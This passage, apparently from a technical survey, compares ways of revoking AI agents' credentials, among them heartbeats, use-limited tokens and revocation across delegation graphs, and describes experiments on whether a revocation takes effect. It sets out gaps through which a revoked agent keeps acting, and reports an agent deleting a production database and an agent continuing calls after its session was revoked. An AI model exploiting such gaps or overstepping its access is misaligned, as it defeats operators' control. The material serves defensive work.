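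Short-lived certificates also depend on accurate clocks. SPIFFE warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that other machines reject, and the error messages won't mention the clock.

For machines without a reliable clock, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats and accepting only a number slightly higher than the last one seen. As described, this scheme would let a child agent save an unused heartbeat and present it much later, because the verifier could not measure how much time had passed.

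### Heartbeats compared with a 40-second token

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. This figure compares a 3,600-second token with a 40-second window, so an OAuth token that lasted 40 seconds would do just as well. If agents renewed such tokens every ten seconds, they could also keep working for about 30 seconds without the issuer, roughly as long as a child agent can work without heartbeats.

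The two designs differ in how much work the issuer does. A central issuer would have to create 1,000 tokens a second for 10,000 agents. A parent signs one heartbeat every ten seconds however many children it has, although it must still deliver 1,000 copies a second to 10,000 of them. For the 50 sub-agents in the running example, a token issuer would create only five tokens a second, so the saving would hardly matter.

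Heartbeats have a clearer advantage when an operator stops an orchestrator but forgets to revoke its sub-agents' access. A central issuer would keep renewing the sub-agents' 40-second tokens until someone intervened. With heartbeats, the sub-agents lose access without further instruction. An orchestrator that issued the 40-second tokens itself would achieve the same result, if services accepted it as an issuer. With either method, an accidental crash of the orchestrator would also stop its sub-agents, even if their work was sound. But a central issuer's failure would stop every agent that depends on it.

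Tokens are easier to introduce than heartbeats, because services that validate tokens already check their expiry times, while heartbeats require a new check at every service. Deochake suggests giving heartbeat-bound OAuth tokens an expiry time of, for example, 24 hours, reasoning that the heartbeat now limits their use. A service that had not added the heartbeat check could accept a revoked agent's token for up to a day, much longer than in the original example. Limiting the token's lifetime to a few minutes would reduce the damage from such a service, but agents would then have to keep renewing their tokens as well.

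## How many actions get through under each method

The methods can also be compared by how many actions get through before access ends. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a 60-second delay in revoking access allows 60 requests at one per second, roughly a person's speed, but 600,000 at 10,000 per second.

### A token as a cached permission

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, borrows a model from computer processors. Each processor core keeps a copy of some data from main memory in a cache, which is faster to read. When one core changes the data, the other cores' copies become stale, and the hardware must discard or refresh them. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that existed when the token was issued. Revocation changes the issuer's record but leaves the token in use.

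Parakhin matches four ways of handling stale copies with four revocation methods. The table gives the largest number of operations that can get through under each method after the issuer revokes a credential. In the table, v is the agent's speed in operations per second, d is the network delay, c is the longest interval between status checks, and L is the credential's lifetime.

| Method | Parakhin's name for it | Upper limit |
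|---|---|---|
| Push | Eager | v × d |
| Check-on-use, with a cached status | Lazy | v × (d + c) |
| Expiry | Lease | v × L |
| Credential limited to n uses | Execution count | n |

Under the first three methods, an agent that works ten times as fast gets ten times as many operations through. Under the last method, the issuer grants a fixed number of operations, and the agent must ask the issuer for more when it has used them up. South also recommends such limits and considers time-based expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents".

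### Why the use limit doesn't depend on speed

The proof assumes that every accepted operation reduces the remaining count by one, that the verifier refuses the credential when the count reaches zero, and that the issuer grants no refill after revocation.

Suppose each refill allows the agent n operations, and it has used k of them when the issuer revokes its credential. The agent gets no more refills, so it can complete at most n − k more operations, which is never more than n. At v operations per second, it uses these up in (n − k)/v seconds, so a faster agent runs out sooner but gets no extra operations.

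The worst case is a revocation just after a refill, when k = 0. If revocations come at random moments during steady work, about n/2 operations get through on average. The bound applies to each credential separately, so an agent with three 50-use credentials could still make 150 calls.

### What the simulation adds

Parakhin tested the bounds in a simulation that divides time into ticks. In the main scenario, a sales agent makes 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. Push notices take five ticks to arrive, status checks happen every 23 ticks, tokens expire after 60 ticks, and the use limit is 50. Push let 500 unauthorized operations through, status checks 2,400, expiry 6,000, and the use limit 50.

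These results largely follow from the parameters. Push gives 100 × 5 = 500 and expiry gives 100 × 60 = 6,000. All ten runs produced the same numbers because the agent's speed never varied. The main result, a 120-fold improvement over expiry, is 6,000 divided by 50, and it would have been 20-fold if tokens had lasted ten ticks instead of 60. The figure for status checks, 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400, assumes a network delay of one tick. The scenario's delay of five ticks would give 2,800.

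The use limit did less well with slow agents. In a second scenario, ten banking agents each had a 50% chance of acting in each tick. Push let through 14.9 operations on average, expiry 29.9, a 60-use limit 32.3 and status checks 35.3. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came.

In a third scenario, a monitor detected a burst of activity and revoked the credentials automatically. The use limit let through 16 operations and expiry let through 2,951, which Parakhin reports as a 184-fold reduction. But the tokens had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended at tick 300, so none of them expired. Status checks let through the fewest operations, 10.8 compared with 108 for push, even though push's bound is lower for the same network delay. This is probably because a simulated check again took about one tick, while a notice took ten.

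### An agent making ten calls a second

Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second, and the operator revokes its access at the worst moment, just after the issuer has created the token, answered a status query or refilled the allowance. The agents in Deochake's tests made about four calls a second, but a script could easily make more than ten.

| Method | Time until access ends | Calls that get through |
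|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with no status check | 3,600 seconds | 36,000 |
| Status cached for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 600 |
| Notice that arrives in 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 |
| 50-use credential | 5 seconds | 50 |

The last two rows match only at this speed. At 100 calls a second, the notice would let 500 calls through, while the use limit would still allow 50. At two calls a second, the notice would let only ten through. In general, a limit of n uses lets fewer calls through than a method that takes t seconds only if the agent makes more than n/t calls a second.

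In the running example, Deochake's 50 sub-agents each make two calls a second. If a revocation notice took two seconds, they could make 200 calls in total before it arrived. If each sub-agent instead held a 50-use credential, together they could make 2,500 calls.

Five seconds is a realistic delay for some services but not for others. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials in which researchers deleted a key and kept sending requests until Google stopped accepting it. The median time was about 16 minutes and the longest nearly 23. At ten calls a second, an agent could make 9,600 attempts in 16 minutes, though many would fail because some of Google's servers refused the key within seconds while others still accepted it. Google closed the report as "won't fix". However, its service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so Google's size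 does not make the longer delay unavoidable.

Frequent status checks can also enforce a revocation quickly. In the tests for *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a gateway that controlled agents' changes to cloud systems polled a revocation service every five seconds. It began refusing revoked permissions after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. An agent making ten calls a second could make 26 calls in the average delay and 52 in the longest.

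These figures leave out jobs that the agent has already started, which, as Zhu and Wang note, can continue without the token.

### When the issuer is unreachable

Suppose the issuer loses contact with the agent and the verifier just as the operator revokes the credential, and the outage lasts more than an hour. Every credential in the next table also expires after an hour, and a verifier that relies on notices tests the notice stream every 30 seconds.

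| Method | Calls if the verifier fails open | Calls if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with no status check | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Status cached for 60 seconds | 36,000 | 600 |
| Pushed notice | 36,000 | 300 |
| 50-use credential, counted by the verifier | 50 | 50 |
| 50-use credential, counted by the issuer | 36,000 | 0 |

The outage doesn't affect the plain one-hour token, because the verifier never contacts the issuer about it. If the verifier fails open, status checks and notices give no more protection than expiry. A verifier that fails closed on notices can accept calls for another 30 seconds if its last successful test came just before the connection broke.

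If the verifier keeps the count itself, it can still enforce the limit when it can't reach the issuer. If the issuer keeps the count, the verifier must then either accept calls it can't count or immediately refuse every call.

Use limits can quickly stop legitimate agents during an outage. At ten calls a second, an agent uses up a 50-use credential within five seconds, while one that had just received a one-hour token could work for almost an hour. Status checks that fail closed can have a similar effect. When researchers cut off the gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, it refused every request once its five-second cache expired.

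### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent's own counter triggers each refill. This works for an honest agent that has lost its permission, but a compromised agent could ignore the counter. A thief could also copy the credential and start again with the full allowance. So the verifier, or a server it consults, must keep the count.

*Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues) addressed this problem for permissions such as opening an office door once. Anyone can copy a signed credential, so using it in one place has to make it unavailable everywhere. Each limited-use credential names a ratifier, an online server that tracks its use. The ratifier records the use and signs an approval valid only for that request.

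Without a shared counter, the total limit is multiplied by the number of separate counters. If three services each count to 50 separately, the agent can make 150 calls. A service that runs on ten machines with separate counters could accept 500 calls by itself.

A shared counter restores the limit, but every call must then wait for it. If the issuer runs the counter, it can check for revocation in the same step and refuse the first call after the decision to revoke. The use limit then adds almost nothing to uncached introspection as a means of revocation. A use limit is most useful where one gateway handles all of an agent's calls and can count them locally.

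With several services, the issuer could instead divide the allowance among them, for example 20 uses at the code repository, 20 at the build pipeline and 10 at the deployment targets. The total stays at 50, but the agent needs a refill whenever it uses up one share, even if it has many uses left elsewhere.

Simultaneous calls can also exceed a use limit. If one use remains and the system checks two requests before subtracting either, both go through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to prevent this when agents buy goods under a shared limit. The system checks the remaining quantity and reserves part of it in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last item.

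Counting each token's uses correctly doesn't prevent repeated actions if the issuer keeps creating new tokens for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again and receives a new single-use token for a second transfer. In the paper's tests, agents proposed the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 tasks with uncertain outcomes, and in 58% of those where the confirmation was lost.

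The proposed remedy attaches the limit to the user's approval and keeps it in a permanent record. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of granting a new allowance. In 7,896 tests with limits of one, two, five and ten actions, no agent exceeded its limit, and the procedure took 0.92 milliseconds on average. Preventing a duplicate transfer also requires the payment service to recognise a repeated request, because the record alone can't show whether an interrupted transfer went through.

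### Use limits compared with very short lifetimes

If a credential allows n uses before it needs a refill, an agent that makes v calls a second needs v/n refills a second. An agent that makes ten calls a second with n = 50 needs a refill every five seconds, so 10,000 such agents would need 2,000 refills a second. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations require contacting the issuer when n = 50, and 10% when n = 10. At n = 1, the agent contacts the issuer for every call.

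The agent can avoid waiting by asking for a refill early, but the new allowance must replace the old one. If the issuer adds 50 uses to the 25 that remain, 75 calls can get through after a revocation.

For an agent that makes a steady ten calls a second, a five-second token would allow 50 calls, the same as a 50-use credential, and would need just as many renewals. The use limit helps when the call rate changes. If an attacker took over the agent and made 1,000 calls a second, the five-second token would allow 5,000 calls, while the 50-use credential would still allow only 50.

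Parakhin distinguishes use limits from rate limits, which slow a revoked agent without ending its access. But a rate limit of ten calls a second with a five-second token also allows about 50 calls in total. Many services already have rate limits and expiry checks, so this combination may be easier to introduce, although idle agents have to renew their tokens more often.

A use limit alone doesn't restrict when a credential can be used. If a credential has 30 uses left and no expiry date, someone who steals it can make those 30 calls months later. Adding a lifetime L limits the number of calls to the use limit n or the call rate times the lifetime, v × L, whichever is smaller.

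### Setting the limit by the action's risk

The bounds treat all actions as equal, but Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the n most damaging ones. Even a single action may do serious damage. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said that an agent deleted the company's production database and backups in a single call. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. A one-use credential with permission to delete the database would have allowed the same call.

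A single call can also undo the revocation. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. An attacker who did this could keep acting after the old key stopped working, so the permission to create credentials needs a stricter limit than most other permissions.

An operator could set each limit by dividing the loss it can accept by the worst loss that one permitted call could cause. If it can accept a loss of $1,000, it might allow 50 refunds of up to $20 or two payments of up to $500. An agent with both allowances could cause a loss of $2,000, so the operator would have to split the $1,000 between them. A call that could delete a database would have a limit below one, so the issuer should not authorize any such calls in advance.

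Limits often work better when they count something other than calls. In a payment example by Bowers and colleagues, the bank's ratifier deducts the price of a purchase from the customer's account, so the balance limits total spending. For access to data, the verifier could count records, since one query might return an entire customer database. Revocation can't recall information that has already reached its recipient, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out.

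Parakhin recommends push for financial operations, expiry for bulk updates to customer records, status checks for analytics and use limits for high-speed services. The recommendation of expiry fits poorly with the main simulation, in which a fast agent synchronising sales records did worst under that method. Push also leaves a short delay during which a large payment could go through.

For actions that are hard to undo, the service should check the permission as it acts. Even with a check on every call, an action can get through if someone withdraws the permission between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a single-use grant for one exact action, which the service uses up in the same step as it performs the action. In one test, coding agents tried to publish 12 changes after losing approval. A service that checked the version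 of the resource but not the approval published all 12, while one that also enforced the approval published none.

The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* likewise requires a single-use permission for each change. It added about 137 milliseconds to a firewall update on AWS, which is acceptable for rare, high-risk changes but not for rapid control loops. The single-use limit covers only part of the process, because the gateway exchanges each permission for an AWS credential that lasts at least 15 minutes. The gateway therefore needs separate controls on how that credential is used. If the gateway fails, no agent can make changes.

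The riskiest requests may need a person's approval. South suggests allowing routine actions automatically and asking the user only about unusual ones, because people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. The risk of an action can also change during a task. For example, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), an agent may lose permission to send data outside the company once it has read confidential material. Tallam also gives each permission its own lifetime, so a dangerous one can expire well before the rest.

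In Deochake's example, the company could require a fresh check for every deployment but allow each sub-agent 20 commits per refill, because developers can reverse a bad commit. The 50 sub-agents together could still push 1,000 bad commits after a revocation, so the company would also need a limit for the whole group.

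## Revocation when agents delegate to other agents

The methods described so far work only if someone knows which credentials to withdraw. In Deochake's example this is easy, because one server issued all 50 tokens. It becomes harder if the orchestrator makes the sub-agents' tokens itself, or if a sub-agent also works for someone else. The operator must then find out which agents hold authority that came from the orchestrator and decide which of them should lose it.

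### Tokens that a holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that its holder can restrict and pass on without contacting the service that issued it. The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

1. The service picks a random identifier and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where K is a key that only the service knows. The token consists of the identifier and s₀.
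2. To restrict the token, the holder writes a condition, such as "read only", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition). The new token contains the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀.
3. When someone presents the new token, the service computes s₀ and s₁ again from K. It compares s₁ with the code in the token and checks that the request meets the condition.

The recipient can add more conditions in the same way but can't remove one, because that would require s₀, which can't be recovered without reversing HMAC. In one of the paper's examples, a web forum has access to data blocks 100 to 500 at a storage service. The forum gives a user a token that works only for block 235, only from a single network address, and expires sooner than the forum's own.

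Only a service that holds K can check such a token. If several services share K, any of them could also forge tokens (Prakash 2026, *AIP*). The Biscuit format avoids this by using public-key signatures. Its first block states the holder's rights, each later block adds restrictions, and any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole token. Prakash's protocol for agent identity builds delegation chains from Biscuit tokens. Each link adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five links took less than a millisecond.

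Narrowing a token leaves no record with its issuer, so the issuer of a macaroon first sees the narrowed token when an agent uses it. The issuer of a Biscuit token may never see the narrowed token, because other services can check it themselves.

### Revoking tokens the issuer has never seen

A narrowed token still contains the blocks of the token it was derived from. According to the Biscuit library documentation on docs.rs, each block has a unique revocation identifier, and a holder can't remove earlier blocks without breaking the signature. A service can therefore look up every block's identifier and refuse the token if the issuer has revoked any of them. If the orchestrator derived 50 tokens from its own, revoking the first block would stop all 50 and any tokens the sub-agents derived from them.

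Stopping just one sub-agent is harder because the issuer needs the identifier of the block that the orchestrator added for that sub-agent. The issuer may have to get this identifier from the orchestrator, which could be the agent causing the trouble. A service that has received the sub-agent's token could also supply the identifier.

Another option is to use macaroons, which let the issuer add a condition requiring a fresh proof from a separate revocation-checking service. No holder can remove the condition, so every token derived from the original stops working once the service stops issuing proofs. However, every agent in the chain then depends on that service being reachable.

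In October 2025, South called revocation along such chains largely unsolved, mainly out of concern about tokens narrowed offline. If a user withdraws the first agent's access, South sees no clear, immediate way to pass that decision down a chain of these tokens. The main alternative is OAuth token exchange, in which an agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for each sub-agent. This simplifies revocation because the server issues every token, but each delegation has to wait for the server. The first version of Prakash's protocol largely avoids the problem by preferring tokens that last less than an hour, with an optional revocation list. That would help little in Deochake's example, where the tokens already last only an hour.

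Block identifiers solve part of South's problem, because they let an issuer revoke tokens it has never seen. The issuer must still get those identifiers to every service that might accept the tokens, and decide which agents should lose access. Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals for delegation chains have four points in common: preserve the chain, narrow authority at each step, tie it to a task and keep evidence for audits. They call this a shared intuition among a few sources, not a settled consensus. The four points don't cover what should happen to an agent that received its authority from two others.

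### Two graphs in which a cascade goes wrong

The simplest rule is a cascade, in which withdrawing an agent's authority also withdraws the authority of every agent below it. This works when each agent has only one parent, as in Deochake's heartbeat hierarchies. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses two small delegation graphs to show how a cascade can fail. In both, the root is a party that verifiers trust from the start.

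In the first graph, the root authorizes A and B, which both authorize C, and C authorizes D. A and B might be scheduling and billing agents that share a database specialist, C, which has an assistant, D. If A withdraws its grant, C still has B's, so C and D should keep working. A cascade would cut off both, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation.

In the second graph, the root authorizes A, A authorizes C, and C authorizes D, which belongs to another organisation. If A withdraws its grant, C and D both lose their authority. But if the first organisation's cascade covers only its own agents, it will revoke C and miss D. This under-revocation leaves D with access that is no longer authorized. It could easily happen, since an OAuth server revokes only the tokens it issued.

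| Withdrawn grant | Agents that should lose access | Full cascade | Cascade within the first organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's grant to C in the first graph | None | C and D | C and D |
| A's grant to C in the second graph | C and D | C and D | C only |

The revocation specification for UCAN, a token format that records each delegation as a signed statement, compares the first case to a person with two cinema tickets. If the cinema cancels one, she can still get in with the other.

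The result can also differ between permissions. In an example from the same specification, Dan receives permissions Y and Z from Bob, and X and Y from Carol, and passes all three to Erin. If someone revokes Carol's grant to Dan, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z, because Bob's grant still covers them. A revocation system therefore has to follow a separate graph of grants for each permission.

### Revoking only the agents that depended on the grant

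VERA's rule covers both graphs. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a chain of grants connects to a root in graph G. If someone withdraws grant e, the agents that should lose access are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where "\" means "except for". These are exactly the agents whose every path from a root used e. An agent with a path that avoids e stays connected when e disappears, while an agent without one does not.

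In the first graph, all four agents remain connected after A withdraws its grant, so T(e) is empty. In the second, reach(G) is {A, C, D} before the withdrawal and {A} afterwards, so C and D lose access. The organisation that D belongs to does not affect this result. The calculation requires two passes through the graph, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

Simultaneous withdrawals need more care. Suppose that A and B both withdraw their grants to C in the first graph. If a system calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, both answers are empty, because each calculation assumes that the other grant still stands. Combining the two answers revokes nobody, although C and D no longer have any authority. The correct calculation removes the whole set R of withdrawn grants at once:

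T(R) = reach(G) \ reach(G without R) = {C, D}.

A system can also process the withdrawals one after another, as long as it deletes A's grant from the graph before it calculates the effect of B's. The mistake occurs when both effects are calculated from the same old copy of the graph, as might happen when two organisations respond to the same incident. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of sets, and missed five agents at worst. They chose only grants to agents with several parents, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the mistake would occur in practice.

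### What the replayed workflows show

The main experiment used LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces. They turned each recorded call from one agent to another into a signed delegation, then calculated which agents each method would revoke if someone withdrew a single grant. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. In eight, agents from different organisations shared one.

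| Method | Correct result in 1,960 withdrawals | Notable cases |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | Kept the shared agent in all 320 cases where another grant remained |
| Full cascade | 35.7% | Revoked the shared agent in all 320 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed at least one agent in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary |

VERA's perfect score shows only that the software calculates its own formula correctly, because the study used that formula to define the right answer. The large totals also overstate the evidence because the repeated runs were deterministic. The 1,960 withdrawals probably represent about 98 different ones, and the 320 shared-agent cases about 16. Liu and colleagues therefore base their estimates on the 25 combinations. Averaged across the combinations, a cascade revoked too many agents for 46.9% of grants (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

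The traces show that real agent software can produce shared agents and export the records that the rule needs. The researchers chose the workflows, so the traces can't establish how common shared agents are in companies. No one withdrew a grant while agents were doing real work. A trace also records only that B called C, and a company might treat that call as a routine handoff that gives C no independent authority. If so, C should stop when A withdraws its grant, but VERA's rule would wrongly keep it running.

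Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications published by other developers. In 31 of these graphs, at least one step had more than one parent, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the test workflows. But the graphs come from source code and show which steps can follow one another, not who authorized whom. The researchers tested revocation on only 18 of the 47 graphs, because the other 29 contained loops.

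### Checking the result without the whole graph

A service in another organisation may not have the full graph, or may not trust the sender's calculation. VERA therefore provides a proof with three parts:

- for each agent that keeps access, an unbroken chain of signed grants from a root
- for each agent that loses access, a complete list of the grants it has accepted, signed by its organisation, with every remaining grant coming from another agent that also loses access
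- a signed roster of all the agents that had access, so that the sender can't leave any out

The signed list prevents a dishonest sender from hiding B's grant to make C look as if it has lost all its authority. In one test, the software rejected all 40 attempts to do this. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took 464 milliseconds, but a service does this only when it receives a revocation, not on every call.

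The scheme still requires all the organisations to trust whoever signs the roster, and each organisation to keep an honest list of the grants its agents have accepted. The proof is about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so every organisation that receives it learns a good deal about the others' agents.

The result is correct only for the withdrawals that the service has seen. If A's withdrawal has arrived but B's has not, the service will conclude that C still has access. Signed checkpoints let the service detect when someone has rolled the log back to an earlier version, but not when someone is withholding new entries. VERA leaves the delivery of withdrawals to other systems, so its rule has to work alongside revocation notices, downloaded lists or short credential lifetimes.

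### When an agent needs several approvals

Under VERA's formula, any one path from a root is enough for an agent to continue. If C needs approval from both A and B, the formula would wrongly let C continue after A withdraws.

Zhu and Wang handle such rules by listing the smallest sets of approvals that would suffice. An agent can keep its authority as long as every approval in at least one set still stands. In the table, E is a third party that can give approval.

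| Approval rule | Smallest sufficient sets | A withdraws | A and B withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | {A}, {B} | C continues | C stops |
| A and B | {A, B} | C stops | C stops |
| Any two of A, B and E | {A, B}, {A, E}, {B, E} | C continues | C stops |

The lists can become long. A rule that requires any five of ten approvals has 252 sufficient sets.

Zhu and Wang also require each task to record which set it relies on. If C is working on a task under A's authority when A withdraws, the task must either stop or, after a new authorization check, switch to a set that doesn't include A. Otherwise C could finish A's task just because B has authorized C for something else. Under VERA's rule, C may keep working, but the rule doesn't specify which of its tasks should continue, and some of them may already be in another service's queue.

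### Why current permissions are not enough

A system has to record who granted each permission, even if it is only used to check who has access now. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe two companies whose lists of current permissions are identical. In both, the company authorizes Agent 1, which authorizes Agent 2 to export data. The second company has also authorized Agent 2 directly. If each company withdraws Agent 1's authority, Agent 2 must stop exporting data in the first but may continue in the second.

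The researchers calculate how much information a system must keep to get every later decision right. With N agents below the root, there can be N(N − 1)/2 grants that don't affect who has access now but could matter after a revocation. In the worst case, the system needs at least one bit for each of these grants, for every permission. That is 1,275 bits, or about 160 bytes, for the orchestrator and its 50 sub-agents, and about 6 MB for 10,000 agents. The record is small, so storing it is easier than keeping it complete when agents delegate offline or across organisations.

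A language model shouldn't keep the record of grants in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested two models, Qwen and Gemma, on 96 pairs of cases that required opposite decisions. Using their own notes, Qwen got both decisions right in 57 pairs and Gemma in 61. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen got both right in 94 pairs and Gemma in 88. In a separate test, a check outside the model blocked all eight unauthorized actions that Qwen attempted.

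The system also needs a rule for grants further down the chain. It can delete them when the agent that made them loses its authority, or leave them dormant. Suppose the operator suspends the orchestrator, repairs it and restores its access. The 50 sub-agents regain access immediately if their grants were dormant, but the orchestrator has to authorize them again if the grants were deleted. Dormant grants are convenient after a false alarm but dangerous after an attack, because restoring the orchestrator's access would also restore access for any agents the attacker had created. VERA's formula treats those later grants as dormant, since it removes only the withdrawn grant from the graph.

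### Revoking a compromised agent everywhere

Withdrawing one grant is appropriate when A no longer needs C. If an attacker has taken over C, however, the fact that B has also authorized it is no reason to let it continue. The operator must get every organisation to withdraw its grants to C, which removes C from the graph altogether. The agents that lose access are then

reach(G) \ reach(G without C).

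In the first graph, these are C and D. If B had also authorized D directly, D would keep its access. That may be unsafe, because the formula only determines which agents still have authority, and C could already have given D malicious instructions.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes a stricter rule for agents that rewrite or copy themselves. When an operator cuts off one version, every later version that depends on its authority also loses access, even if it was offline at the time and presents an old credential afterward. Such a version can continue only if someone with separate authority explicitly approves it. This rule would suit Deochake's example, because the orchestrator was producing flawed patches and may have given bad instructions even to a sub-agent that another team had also authorized.

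After revoking a compromised agent's grants, the company should de-provision the agent, as South recommends. It notifies every other organisation that accepts the agent, and each removes the agent from its own access lists.

A stolen signing key does the same kind of damage here as at a CA. In VERA, an organisation's key signs the grants that its agents make, so removing one agent would not stop the thief. Other organisations would have to stop accepting the key, which would also mean rejecting every legitimate grant it had signed.

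## Checking that a revocation has taken effect

An agent's activity may continue even after the operator receives confirmation that the authorization server has changed its record and every service has acknowledged the revocation notice. A service may store the notice without passing it to the machines that check credentials, and work that the agent started earlier may continue without the credential.

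### Six stages of a revocation

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide a revocation into six stages. They study gateways that sit between agents and tools and keep a local copy of each agent's permissions. A receiver collects notices from the issuer and passes each one to several gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The notice may never be sent |
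| Queued | The sender has saved a signed notice | Delivery may fail |
| Acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery | The receiver may lose the notice |
| Stored | The receiver has checked and saved the notice | Some gateways may never get it |
| Enforced | Every gateway has saved the change and issued a receipt | A call may already have gone through |
| No further effects | No protected action has gone through any listed gateway during a set period | Later calls and unlisted gateways are not covered |

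A revocation is complete only if the issuer has committed it, every gateway enforces it, and no further effects occur during the period. The stages in between only record progress. An acknowledgement under the Shared Signals Framework is not evidence that every gateway enforces the revocation or that effects have stopped. Neither is the optional completion message in Parecki's proposal, which does not require receipts from gateways.

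### Why the first four stages are not enough

Suppose a company has two receivers, each serving four gateways. In one case, all eight gateways refuse every call after the revocation. In another, the link between a receiver and one gateway fails just after the receiver stores the notice, so that gateway still has the old permission and lets a call through.

The issuer's record, the queue, the acknowledgements and the stored notices are identical in both cases, so a procedure that uses only this evidence must produce the same result in both. It will either wrongly report the revocation as complete in the second case or fail to confirm that it succeeded in the first.

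Evidence from the gateways and tools can distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues note that a stronger assumption would also work, for example that gateways fail closed. If every gateway refuses all tokens after 30 seconds without contact from its receiver, a gateway that loses contact will stop accepting the revoked token within 30 seconds, so the operator doesn't need a receipt from it. However, that gateway will also refuse legitimate agents until contact is restored.

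### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

The main experiment used 16 machines in Amazon's cloud, eight of which were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a controller that caused the fault.

Each of the 30 rounds had a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In each phase, the program logged in, logged out to trigger a revocation, and then made 225 calls with the revoked permission. Each successful call would create a file or a database row. In the fault phase, a firewall rule on receiver B blocked only its messages to its four gateways, which could still receive calls and reach the tools. To measure the results, the researchers inspected the files and database rows directly instead of trusting the gateways' replies.

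In every fault phase, receiver B acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, or 49.78% of the total, and each call created its file or row. No call succeeded in the normal phases or after the researchers removed the firewall rule. A second set of 16 machines produced the same numbers.

The way the program assigned calls fixed the 49.78% in advance. It gave calls to the eight gateways in turn, so each received 28, and one of receiver A's gateways received one extra. Receiver B's four gateways therefore had 112 of the 225 calls. If the fault had cut off only one of them, 28 calls (12.4%) would have gone through. The 60 fault phases repeated the same predetermined result, so they aren't 60 independent observations. The experiment measures what happens when this link breaks but doesn't estimate how often such links break in practice.

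Sending the notice by another route may not fix the problem, because a later poll can't recover a pushed notice that the receiver acknowledged and stored but failed to pass on. In a related test, a receiver did get its notice by polling Keycloak, and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. If a receiver fails to pass on a notice, it could keep trying until every gateway returns a receipt, or the gateways could read a separate list of revocations.

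The researchers also reproduced the fault on one machine with different software for making access decisions. The file service's copy of the permissions missed the update, and 112 calls again went through. The number was the same because 112 of the 225 calls happened to involve files.

### How a live agent responded

A replayed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues tested an agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini and attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition.

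The researchers revoked the agent's session after its first tool call had finished but before it received the result. They waited until both receivers had verified the notice and then let the agent continue.

| | Revocation enforced | Notice stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to data | 0 | 145 |

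Enforcement stopped every later call. When gateways refused its calls, the agent soon gave up, making about two later calls per run (31 in total). When they allowed the calls, it made about 19 per run (344 in total). The difference between these totals doesn't measure how much damage the fault caused, because the agent chose each step in response to the last. Some of the allowed calls also changed nothing, and two of the 18 runs with later calls made no changes at all.

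The agent also completed only four of the 60 runs correctly, including those without a revocation, so the test is weak evidence about agents that do their work well. But an agent that fails at its task can still alter files it should no longer be able to touch.

### The completion monitor and two missed targets

The researchers turned the six stages into a monitoring program. Before monitoring begins, the operator lists the gateways and calls to check and sets an observation period. The program then compares the gateways' receipts with separate records of which calls went through and what they changed. It reports that the revocation is complete within those limits, that enforcement is partial, that evidence is missing, or that a violation has occurred. If a receipt arrives late, the program still reports any violation that occurred.

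In a comparison of eight cases, only one revocation was complete. A rule that treated stored notices as proof of completion was wrong in the other seven, and a rule that required a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five. In three of those five, a prohibited action had already been allowed or carried out. In the other two, the observation period was still open or the evidence about effects was missing. The monitor classified all eight correctly, but the researchers wrote the cases and defined completion themselves, so the result shows only that the monitor follows their definition and which mistakes the simpler rules make.

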